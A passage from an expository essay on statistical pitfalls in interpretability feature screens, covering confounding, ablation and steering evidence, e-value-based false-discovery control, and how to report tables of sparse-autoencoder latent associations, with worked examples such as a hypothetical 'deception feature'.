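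Arnold and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which cancer patients will develop blood clots. An automatic procedure reduced twenty candidate predictors to two: the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer is a marker of clots and not a cause of them, but a predictor doesn't need to be a cause. A latent that responds to signs that a model has already made an error could be equally useful in a hallucination detector.

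A second defence is that a joint regression can describe a population without making any causal claim. This defence came up in a dispute over a COVID-19 study, *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020), which linked the health records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths and entered many characteristics into one regression. A preprint of the study reported that current smokers had a slightly lower risk of death. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020), in *Response to Goldeacre et al.*, objected that the preprint's terms "confounding" and "protective effect" were causal, and that a causal claim about each characteristic would need its own analysis. They also noted that people on Twitter had already concluded that smoking was protective.

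The published paper included further regressions for smoking. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher rate of death than among people who had never smoked:

| Characteristics held fixed | Hazard ratio for current smokers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| All characteristics | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.97 |

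Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the regressions that adjust for respiratory disease compare smokers with non-smokers whose lungs are equally bad. Those non-smokers must have become ill for some other reason, which may itself make COVID-19 more dangerous. Here smoking is A, respiratory disease is B and the other reason is U. Williamson and colleagues state that the ratio of 0.89 has no causal interpretation and that their results do not support a protective effect of nicotine.

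The critics repeated the charge in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* (2021). The study team's reply, *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, agreed that readers should not interpret the results causally and that causal analyses need to take one factor at a time. But it argued that description is a third aim, as important as prediction and causal explanation. Describing who is dying of a new disease can suggest hypotheses and show which data a prediction tool would need. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo also accept such studies when a phenomenon is new or poorly understood, provided the researchers call the results associations within a particular model.

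This defence is sound, and it applies to many feature screens because researchers still know little about most latents. But it requires a reason for holding the other characteristics fixed. Anyone deciding whom to protect first would want to know the death rate among smokers as they are, with whatever lung disease smoking has given them. The critics made a related point when they questioned whether a single adjusted ratio is useful on its own.

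Sticking to description is also hard. Williamson and colleagues noted that the hazard ratios for Black, South Asian and mixed ethnic groups fell only from 1.62–1.88 to 1.43–1.48 after full adjustment, and concluded that existing disease and deprivation explain only a small part of the excess risk. That conclusion is a causal claim because it divides a total effect into direct and indirect parts, and an unmeasured cause of both disease and death could make the division wrong. A researcher makes the same kind of claim by writing that a feature's association with errors "is not explained by length" because adjusting for length barely changed it.

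A single coefficient can also be a poor description of an association that varies. The study's overall hazard ratio for high blood pressure was 0.89, but when the researchers let it vary with age, it ranged from 3.10 for adults under 40 to 0.73 for those over 80. Feature effects may vary just as much, because networks are nonlinear. A researcher can add a product term, such as A × B, to let the association of A depend on B. The coefficient of A then describes only texts in which B is zero. If B is an SAE latent, zero is its usual value and means it is off. Zero may be unusual for a neuron, so in that case the researcher should first subtract a typical activation from B.

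### What it means for a feature not to matter

Much of the confusion over coefficients comes from the many ways in which a feature can fail to matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several kinds of irrelevance exactly and work out which kind each common method tests. Feature A shows how far the answers can differ when the researcher has measured only A and B:

| Kind | The feature is irrelevant if | A method that targets it | Result for feature A |
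|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | it is statistically independent of the output | mutual information | relevant (correlation of 0.56) |
| Conditional | it adds no information once the other features are known | knockoffs | almost irrelevant (correlation of −0.08 with B fixed) |
| Risk-based | the best possible prediction is just as good without it | refitting without the feature | almost irrelevant (91.31% of variance explained instead of 91.36%) |
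| Functional | the function that computes the output does not depend on it | integrated gradients | relevant (direct effect of 0.2) |
| Causal | setting it to different values never changes the output | an experiment | relevant (total effect of 0.5) |

All five answers are correct. If the direct effect of U were about 0.356 instead of 0.4, and all the variables were normally distributed, A would be conditionally irrelevant. Knockoffs would then correctly treat A as a null feature, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that changing A has no effect.

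Even when no variable is missing, a cause can add no information once other variables are known. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, yet changing X changes Y. In their simulations with such chains, correlation gave high importance to the early members. MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any set of other features, gave the intermediate members none. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things, so a benchmark that compared their scores would mostly reflect which quantity its designer wanted to measure.

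The opposite error is also possible. In another simulation, hidden variables caused the outcome and the measured features were noisy copies of them, so the features were statistically relevant to the outcome but had no effect on it. A latent that tracks a prompt's topic without affecting the model's answer would also look relevant.

Screens that test one feature at a time can miss features that predict errors only in combination. Suppose two features each turn on independently half of the time, and the model makes an error whenever exactly one of them is on. Together the two features predict every error, but each alone is independent of the errors, so the screen finds neither.

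Risk-based irrelevance also depends on the type of model making the predictions. A feature that is the square of another adds no information, but a linear probe may still need it because the probe cannot compute the square itself. A drop in a linear probe's accuracy after removing a feature therefore does not prove that the feature carried unique information.

The framework is more helpful for choosing a method than for sorting features. Each definition depends on whether a feature's relevance is exactly zero, and in a large network few features will be exactly irrelevant in most of these senses. A score of zero can also be misleading, because positive and negative influences can cancel. This can happen when integrated gradients adds up a feature's influence along a path between two inputs, or when partial dependence averages predictions over the other features.

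Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when the feature's value is assigned at random. Random assignment breaks the link between the feature and its causes, including unmeasured ones like U, so the researcher doesn't need an adjustment set. Smoking and age are rarely assigned at random, but a researcher can set an activation inside a network to any value.

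## What ablation and steering can establish

Setting a feature's value by ablation or steering removes confounding for the same reason random assignment does. In the refusal example, a researcher can raise A by 1 and run the same text again. The unmeasured feature U keeps its value, so Y rises by A's total effect of 0.5, whereas the regression without U gave −0.025.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that the network adds no randomness of its own, so the text and the edit together determine the output. The effect of the edit on one text is therefore exact, and sampling error arises only when the researcher generalises from some texts to others.

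Guo and colleagues measured how far such effects differ from what associations predict. For latents in four models, they regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on how far the last token's activations pointed in a latent's direction, and treated the coefficient as the predicted effect. They then computed the effect of a small nudge in that direction from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activations. This takes one backward pass per prompt. The median effect was 2.8% to 4.6% of the prediction, depending on the model. When they steered the models by small amounts, the results matched the gradients almost exactly.

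For ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted zero for any latent that fired only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

An ablation measures a total effect, because every later layer recomputes its activations from the changed input. The total effects of two features therefore may not sum to their combined effect. Lowering either feature A or feature B by 1 lowers Y by 0.5, but holding both 1 below their usual values lowers Y by 0.7, not 1.0, because part of A's effect passes through B.

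### Specific effects and general damage

An effect on the output doesn't confirm a feature's label. Ablating a "chemistry" latent could make a model worse at chemistry by making it worse at everything. Suppressing the "hallucination neurons", for example, lowered accuracy on trivia questions only slightly more than suppressing random neurons did.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* separates the two possibilities for a simple kind of label, the next token. The researchers trained SAEs on layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410M, with 6,144 or 8,192 latents each. They split 1,200 Wikipedia sequences by article, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to name the latents and 20% to test them.

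To name a latent, the researchers found the next token that was most enriched when it fired. Enrichment is the token's frequency after the latent fires, divided by its overall frequency. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per SAE had an enrichment above 4, and they took the 150 highest. A typical one had an enrichment of about 55.

They then subtracted each latent's contribution from the network's activations and measured the rise in prediction loss, which is larger when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. For a latent named after token C, the specificity score is

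S = (rise in loss where C comes next − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error of this difference

If the loss rises by 0.30 before C and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.5. Damage that is equal everywhere cancels out. The researchers counted a latent as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss before C had risen.

Some tokens might still suffer more damage than others, whichever latent the researchers remove. For each selected latent, they also ablated three control latents from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different names. They scored these controls on the selected latent's token. Of the 600 selected latents, 191 had a token that was too rare in the test texts and four had no suitable control, which left 405.

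| Model and layer | Latents | Supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

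Overall, 45% of the selected latents passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a latent does, but more than half of these highly enriched latents failed the test. Even among the ten most enriched latents per SAE, only 55% passed.

The rate of 0.005 is low partly because the study used a majority rule for the three controls. With one control per latent, the rate was 0.02. Chance alone would put S above 1.96 at a rate of about 0.025, so removing an equally active latent seems to have had almost no specific effect on the token.

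The 0.45 figure excludes the untestable latents. Counting them as unsupported lowers it to 0.31, but that seems too harsh, since one token, the "send" in "Townsend", accounts for 118 of them and was common in one article used for naming but absent from the test texts.

The researchers also committed to a written analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, which gave 0.46 for the selected latents and 0.07 for the controls. They then made several changes, including the separate data for naming and testing and the extra controls, all of which they list. The gap between selected latents and controls was large both times, so the main finding doesn't depend on these changes.

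### Why an unsupported feature is not refuted

A latent can fail the test because it has no specific effect or because the test missed the effect. Positive controls, interventions that should have the effect, help to separate these explanations. As a positive control, the study removed, for each token, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise that token's score the most.

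In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In Pythia-410M, removing them often damaged the prediction of other tokens more than that of the intended one, including in 93% of cases at layer 8. Because the controls failed at that layer, they can't be used to measure the test's sensitivity there. The test could evidently still detect some effects, since it supported 42% of the selected latents at the same layer.

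For Pythia-160M alone, ablation supported 40% of the selected latents. If the test detected real effects of latents as often as it detected the positive controls (90%), the true share would be about 44% (0.40/0.90). The test is probably less sensitive to latents, because the control directions were the ones with the strongest local effect and the researchers computed them on the test texts. The researchers also relied on the controls only in the model where they had worked, so the 90% is somewhat inflated.

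In a second intervention, the researchers activated each latent where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped to predict its token. It did for 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. This test had no matched controls, so some of these effects may be what any similar activation would produce. Neither intervention supported 30% of the latents, but these could still have effects too small to detect in 240 sequences, or effects on something other than the next token.

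The same study's labels were unusually easy to test because "predicts C" identifies which output should change. The steering results of Ma and colleagues were hard to interpret partly because a label such as "reasoning" doesn't identify one.

### Selection among thousands of interventions

Interventions remove confounding but not chance, as Enkhbayar notes. Suppose a researcher ablates all 6,144 latents of a Pythia-160M SAE, and none has a specific effect. About 154 would still have an S above 1.96 by chance, and the highest S would be around 3.7. If the researcher published only the latent with the highest S, its reported effect would be too large because it was selected for that score.

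A gradient approximates the effect of every latent at once, so a researcher can screen latents by their effects almost as easily as by their associations.

One remedy is to test fewer latents and to choose them using different texts from those used in the tests. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a latent a candidate if it passes an association screen, "validated" if it also passes on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if it then passes the interventions. The acceptance tests on Pythia followed a similar order. Ablation supported 183 of the 405 latents, but about ten of those would be expected to pass by chance, and there is no way to tell which.

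Researchers ablate every latent on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated in ways that the Benjamini-Hochberg correction may not cover. They also tend to look at results as they come in and run more prompts if the evidence is nearly strong enough, which the usual corrections for multiple comparisons don't account for.

### E-values from paired ablations

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, poster at the ICML 2026 Hypothesis Testing Workshop) deals with both weaknesses by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true (Wang and Ramdas, 2020, *False discovery rate control with e-values*). A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

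An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. Khera builds one for each latent from paired ablations, which compare the model's output on the same prompt with and without the latent. In a simplified version, the null hypothesis is that an ablation is as likely to help the correct answer as to hurt it. The researcher starts with a capital of 1, which grows by half each time an ablation hurts and falls by half each time one helps.

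Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so no betting or stopping strategy can raise the average capital above 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and stop whenever they like. If the ablation hurts on 17 of 20 prompts, the capital is 1.5¹⁷ × 0.5³, or about 123.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the general rule, which multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B − m) at each step. B is an outcome between 0 and 1, m is its average under the null hypothesis, and λ is the stake, which the researcher sets before seeing B. The example uses m = 0.5 and λ = 1. In that paper's experiments, adjusting the stake to the earlier results required 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than a simpler method that ignores how much the outcomes vary.

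This freedom to stop reduces statistical power somewhat. An ordinary one-sided test of 17 out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.0013. For the same data, an e-value of 123 corresponds to a p-value of 1/123, or about 0.008, which is weaker evidence.

To test K latents at a target FDR of α, Wang and Ramdas propose the e-BH rule, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
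2. Compare the one at rank k with K/(αk).
3. Find the largest k at which the e-value is at least this cutoff.
4. Declare that latent and every latent ranked above it.

With ten latents and a target of 5%, the first five cutoffs are 200, 100, 67, 50 and 40. Suppose the largest e-values are 450, 120, 61, 55 and 12, and the rest are below 12. The third e-value misses its cutoff but the fourth passes, so the rule selects the top four latents.

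The following proof that the rule controls the FDR is similar to the one in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025). If the rule declares R latents, each has an e-value, e, of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the null latents' e-values. There are at most K null latents, and each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

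The proof doesn't assume independence, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the guarantee also holds if the researcher stops the whole screen at a point chosen by looking at the data. But according to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), the rule's actual FDR is often far below the target, so it misses real effects.

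Khera's results fit this description. On an artificial task with known answers and a target false discovery rate of 5%, the method made no false findings in ten runs, and it found latents in proportion to the size of their effects. On GPT-2 small, with prompts like the "John and Mary" sentences, it selected six of 89 candidates. Under the e-BH rule, each of the six needed an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, which is strong evidence. Five of the six already had published descriptions that fit the task.

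Khera also reports that knockoffs with bell-curve copies found none of the 89. This comparison is limited evidence because knockoffs don't test for an effect on the output. Also, at a target of 5%, their selection rule allows either no latents or at least 20, so it could not have selected just six even if only six of the candidates mattered.

### Redundant paths

Khera calls the criterion "causal necessity", but a model may not need a latent whose removal has a clear average effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, the researchers ablated latents that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small. Each latent contributed measurably to predicting its own name. But when they ablated fifteen together, the model still gave the right answer on 98% of the prompts.

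Redundancy can also hide a contribution completely. Suppose a model refuses exactly when at least one of two latents fires, and both fire on every dangerous request. Ablating either latent alone changes nothing, but ablating both ends all refusals. Ablating one latent at a time would therefore miss the only two that matter. Steering would reveal them, because activating either one on a harmless request produces a refusal. Similar redundancy may explain some of the 100 latents in the Pythia study that passed only when the researchers activated them.

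Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the latent most strongly associated with GPT-2's failures. Removing it at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts did not change the outcome. They leave open whether the latent has no role in the failures or shares its role with other latents that fired at the same time.

Testing groups of latents would help, but 8,192 latents form about 34 million pairs, and larger groups are even more numerous. Researchers therefore need a reason to test a particular group, such as a strong correlation between its members.

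### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can also put the network in a state that no text would produce. The edit does cause the result, but the result may have little to do with how the network normally works.

Setting an SAE latent to zero usually keeps it within its normal range, since most latents are at zero most of the time. For an attention head, zero can be far from any normal output. A LessWrong post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes a latent whose activation fell by 57% when the author replaced one head's output with zeros, but rose by 7% when the author used the head's average output instead. Zero ablation had suggested that this head drove the latent, and mean ablation removed the evidence for it.

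Steering at a high enough strength pushes activations outside their normal range. Guo and colleagues steered latents by an amount scaled to their highest observed activation, and the gradient predicted the direction of nearly every effect. But at five times that strength, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half their size. An effect at such a strength is weak evidence about what the latent does at ordinary activations. Even an ordinary activation can be abnormal in context, as when a researcher turns on a latent for legal terms in the middle of a recipe.

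There is no single correct way to ablate or steer a neuron or feature, so a reported effect means little without a description of what the researcher changed, by how much and on which texts.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

If researchers could tell from a clear label what a latent does to the output, SAEs with more interpretable latents should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token.

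To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new sequences would activate it. To measure steering, they amplified a latent while the model answered everyday instructions, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that expresses the concept in gibberish scores zero. They chose the steering strength on five instructions and measured the score on five others, so that picking the best strength would not inflate the score.

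Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

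The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and was slightly negative for the two least sparse groups. Each group contained only 15 SAEs, and only the interval for the sparsest group lay clearly above zero. The pattern suggests that agreement is stronger for sparser SAEs, but much of the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's distribution over next tokens. This raised steering scores by 52.5% compared with an earlier selection method, and the agreement between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. They take this as evidence that the gap is widest among the most effective latents. Part of the fall may come from the selection itself, because if the remaining latents all steer well, their steering scores vary less and interpretability has less variation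 to predict.

These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether, within one SAE, the latents with better descriptions are better for steering.

Guo and colleagues offer more direct evidence on choosing individual latents. They selected up to ten latents per task by the gradient estimate and ablated them on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, this changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating latents selected by correlation. But they counted changes in either direction, so lowering the log-probability counted as much as raising it by the same amount.

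## How to report a full table of feature associations

The main reason to publish every estimate from a feature screen is that other people can then correct and combine them. Suppose three teams screen the same 10,000 public latents on different texts, with 200 texts per class. A latent with a true d of 0.3 has a 6% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold in any one screen. If the teams publish only the latents that pass, there is a 17% chance that at least one paper lists it, and its reported d will average about 0.5. If they publish every estimate, anyone can average the three for this latent. The average has a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.1, so the latent has a 74% chance of passing, and its reported d averages 0.33 when it does.

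Averaging the three teams' results makes sense only if they measured the same thing. Rows within a single table can also estimate different things, even though they look alike. In the refusal example, features A and B had equal total effects but very different coefficients, and a reader who saw only the column of coefficients could not tell that the total effects were equal.

### Why label rather than withhold

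Some medical researchers would leave such numbers out. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) advises stroke researchers that the coefficients of control variables are "not worth reporting" when a regression estimates one causal effect. *Common pitfalls in critical care research* gives the same advice, because the regression does not estimate the effects of its controls. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would rather have researchers explain what each coefficient is than ban tables with many coefficients.

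The two positions differ less for feature screens than they seem to. The advice to withhold coefficients applies to controls, such as length and topic, not to the features being screened, and a table of features can omit the controls' coefficients. Churilov and colleagues also hold that confounding is a flaw only when an association is read causally, so a confounded association still describes the data correctly. Withholding features does more harm than withholding controls, because the few features that remain are the ones whose estimates chance is most likely to have raised.

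Neither side tests whether labels change how people read a table. A general warning in the text is easy to miss, so putting the label in the row seems safer. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo do this in an invented table of factors associated with poorly controlled diabetes. Insulin has a ratio of 1.67, which makes it look as if insulin worsens control, and they note in the same row that patients on insulin may already have had more severe disease.

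### What the table needs

Information that applies to every row can go above the table: the model, the layer, the SAE, the source of the texts, the definition of the label, the pooling rule and the unit of observation. The number of features tested belongs there too, along with any filter. If a researcher drops rarely active latents and tests the remaining 10,000 out of 32,768, the number tested is 10,000. If they keep the 10,000 with the largest difference between the classes, the number tested is 32,768, because the filter has already used the labels.

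The other information can differ from row to row:

| Column | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Estimand and adjustment set | None alone, but it determines which rows are comparable |
| Estimate on the selection texts, with an interval | The feature is worth testing |
| Estimate on held-out texts, with an interval | The feature predicts the label in new texts of the same kind |
| Held-out estimate after adjustment | The listed properties, as measured, do not account for the whole association |
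| Baseline | The association is stronger than random weights would produce |
| Closely correlated features | The finding may belong to a group |
| Intervention, with its method, strength and matched controls | Changing the feature changes a named output on the tested prompts |
| Status | The researcher planned the test in advance, or did not |

If nobody ran a test, the cell should read "not tested", since readers could mistake a blank for a null result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well instead of only one, and the column for correlated features follows that recommendation.

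The table needs an intervention column because a feature that ranks high for association may have little effect on the output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first for association hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after their main analyses, so it shows that a lower-ranked latent can have a larger effect, but not how often this happens.

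Joshi and colleagues explain that if an intervention on some activations changes how often a model refuses, the result supports a claim about the tested conditions. It does not show that those activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against new ways of getting around refusals.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that anyone making a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. In an experiment they describe, changing the apparently correct direction in a network produced the expected behaviour, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it, so the effect, though real, did not single out the first direction. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Their second audit, of 30 papers, also found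 no such section, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that searches DNA and RNA sequences for interpretable features, produces a report much like this table. It removes features that barely vary, groups the rest by correlation and opens the held-out set only once to compute all its held-out scores. Under the heading "Does the model need the feature?", it also reports the results of refitting its predictive model without each feature. In a table of network features, those results would belong with the associations, because refitting a predictive model doesn't change anything inside the network.

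### One entry from start to finish

Suppose a paper reports "the deception feature, d = 1.2, adjusted for length" (all numbers here are illustrative). The researcher started with 32,768 latents, dropped those active on fewer than 1% of a model's answers, tested the remaining 10,000 on 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and reported the latent with the largest d.

The 100 answers came from 20 scenarios, with five answers each, and each scenario's answers were either all deceptive or all honest. If two answers to the same scenario correlate at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the standard error is √1.8 = 1.34 times the naive one. The estimate is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero instead of 6. With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.56, so the latent is a promising candidate that falls just short of significance.

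The researcher then measures this one latent on 400 new answers to 80 new scenarios, again adjusting for length, and d falls to 0.9. Some fall was likely, because the latent had ranked first among 10,000.

The two kinds of answer differ in prompt type as well as length. Suppose that, at any given length, 80% of the deceptive answers and 30% of the honest ones come from role-play prompts, and that role-play raises the latent's activation by 0.8 standard deviations whether or not the answer is deceptive. Role-play then accounts for (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.4 standard deviations of the difference, which leaves 0.5.

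With some further tests, the full entry could look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Features tested | 10,000 of 32,768, filtered without using the labels |
| Unit of observation | One answer, clustered by scenario |
| Estimand | Difference in mean activation between deceptive and honest answers, in standard deviations |
| Selection estimate, adjusted for length | 1.2 (0.63 to 1.77) |
| Held-out estimate, adjusted for length | 0.9 (0.62 to 1.18) |
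| Held-out estimate, adjusted for length and role-play | 0.5 (0.21 to 0.79) |
| Baseline: top latent in each of 20 random networks, same adjustment | 0.3 at most |
| Latents that correlate with it above 0.9 | 6 |
| Fall in the share of deceptive answers after ablation | 2 points, against 1 for matched controls; difference 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Status | Selection exploratory, held-out test planned |

The original claim could then become: "This latent is more active in deceptive answers than in honest ones of the same length and prompt type (held-out d = 0.5, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.79). Six other latents are closely correlated with it. Ablating it had no detectable specific effect on how often the model deceived."

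This is a much weaker claim. A d of 1.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80, and a d of 0.5 to only 0.64. The revised claim omits "the" because any of the six correlated latents might do as well. It omits the name "deception feature" because the table doesn't show what else activates the latent. The latent might also fire when the model honestly summarises a story about a liar, which the researcher could easily test. The ablation doesn't rule out a role in deception, since its interval includes an effect of 5 points.

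### Separate checks in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* keeps these kinds of evidence separate. The model, PolarBERT, takes as input the pulses of light recorded by a detector in the Antarctic ice and estimates the direction of the neutrino that caused them. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's final summary of each event. They divided a million simulated events into separate sets, with 85% for training and checking the SAE, 7% for finding candidates, 6% for validating them and 2% for interventions. They also set the rule for each verdict before running the held-out evaluation it applied to.

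The protocol has three checks:

1. **Association:** a main candidate needs an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events, and the researchers then score it again on the validation events.
2. **Selectivity:** it must still separate the two classes after the researchers match events on properties such as total light, number of pulses and true direction.
3. **Causal relevance:** ablating it must change a particular output by more than a set minimum and by clearly more than ablating 20 control latents with similar firing rates.

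Latent 640 responded to events that were both bright and "clean", the researchers' term for having little noise. Its AUROC was 0.913 on the discovery events, 0.911 on the validation events and 0.787 in the strictest matched comparison. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUROC of 0.821, so the researchers named it "bright-clean" rather than just "clean".

Ablating latent 640 raised the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the control latents. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. The researchers also trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error. Ablating latent 640 raised this prediction by about 36% (on a scale of one plus the error in degrees), far more than ablating the controls did. Corresponding latents in three other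 SAEs, trained from different random seeds, showed the same pattern for both outputs. The intervention column therefore has to name the output, because "not used by the model" would have been true only of the first one.

The published ranking has 13 rows, and the researchers marked nine of them as rejected. One of the other four, latent 973, failed the selectivity check, and the researchers listed it as "support only". Yet ablating it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events. A table of only validated latents would have left out one that the direction output depends on heavily.

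Readers can also use the rejected rows to question the rules. A latent can reach an AUROC of 0.75 only if it fires on at least half of the positive events, so the first check excludes any latent that is precise but narrow. Latent 946 may be such a case. Among the events that activated it most, clean events were 15 times as common as usual, about the same as for latent 640. But it fired on only 1.4% of events, and its AUROC was 0.601 before matching and 0.510 after. The drop suggests confounding, although a narrow latent would score low after matching even without it.

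The study also gives a small measurement of the winner's curse, though on detector events rather than text. The AUROCs of the three retained latents changed by −0.002, −0.004 and +0.008 between the discovery and validation events. With about 70,000 discovery events, chance error could inflate the AUROCs very little, but it could inflate them far more in a screen of a few hundred texts. Differences between SAEs were a bigger problem. In the main SAE, the latent for noisy events passed every selectivity check that the data allowed, but none of the other three SAEs had a counterpart that did. An extra column for replication across SAEs would therefore be useful.

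### Exploratory lists and preregistration

A ranked list from a first screen can only suggest hypotheses. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) treats such work as exploratory, meaning that it aims to find out what is possible, and asks only that researchers label it that way. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory, as if the study had set out to test it, leads to overconfidence.

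Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting or looking at the data. For a feature screen, the plan could cover only the second stage and name the shortlisted features, the adjustment set for each, the test and the smallest d that would count as a success. Without a plan, a researcher might try four adjustment sets on the held-out texts and report the most impressive result, and readers could not tell. A public plan makes this selection visible, but it does not address confounding.

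*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values inside language models, for example, includes a table that lists the status of each analysis, such as preregistered, exploratory or pilot, next to its outcome. One preregistered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points on variants of a set of maths problems. The researchers reported this result as unclear because they had set a bar of 8.25 points beforehand, without which they could easily have presented the gain as a success.

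The researcher should also disclose what they tried before writing the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template for reporting how many versions of the prompts researchers explored and which models they tried, because such experiments are easy to repeat until something works. Screens are also easy to repeat, and the equivalent would be a list of the layers, SAEs and pooling rules that the researcher tried. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated descriptions of features, discloses, for example, that a first attempt at one analysis used only eight features and gave a higher figure than the full set did.

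*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) disputes the distinction behind these rules, arguing that if "confirmatory" just means preregistered, it is circular to call confirmatory results more credible. It also argues that a plan records what particular researchers knew and when, which is irrelevant to how well the data support a hypothesis. This is partly right for feature screens. When someone first thought of a hypothesis doesn't change how well a held-out d of 0.5 supports it, but the number of other estimates the researcher could have reported instead does.

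*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, raises a different worry, that supervisors may steer students away from exploration if preregistered papers seem more trustworthy and are easier to publish. That would be a loss for interpretability research. Preregistering only the tests of a shortlist would reduce the risk, because the first screen could stay open-ended.
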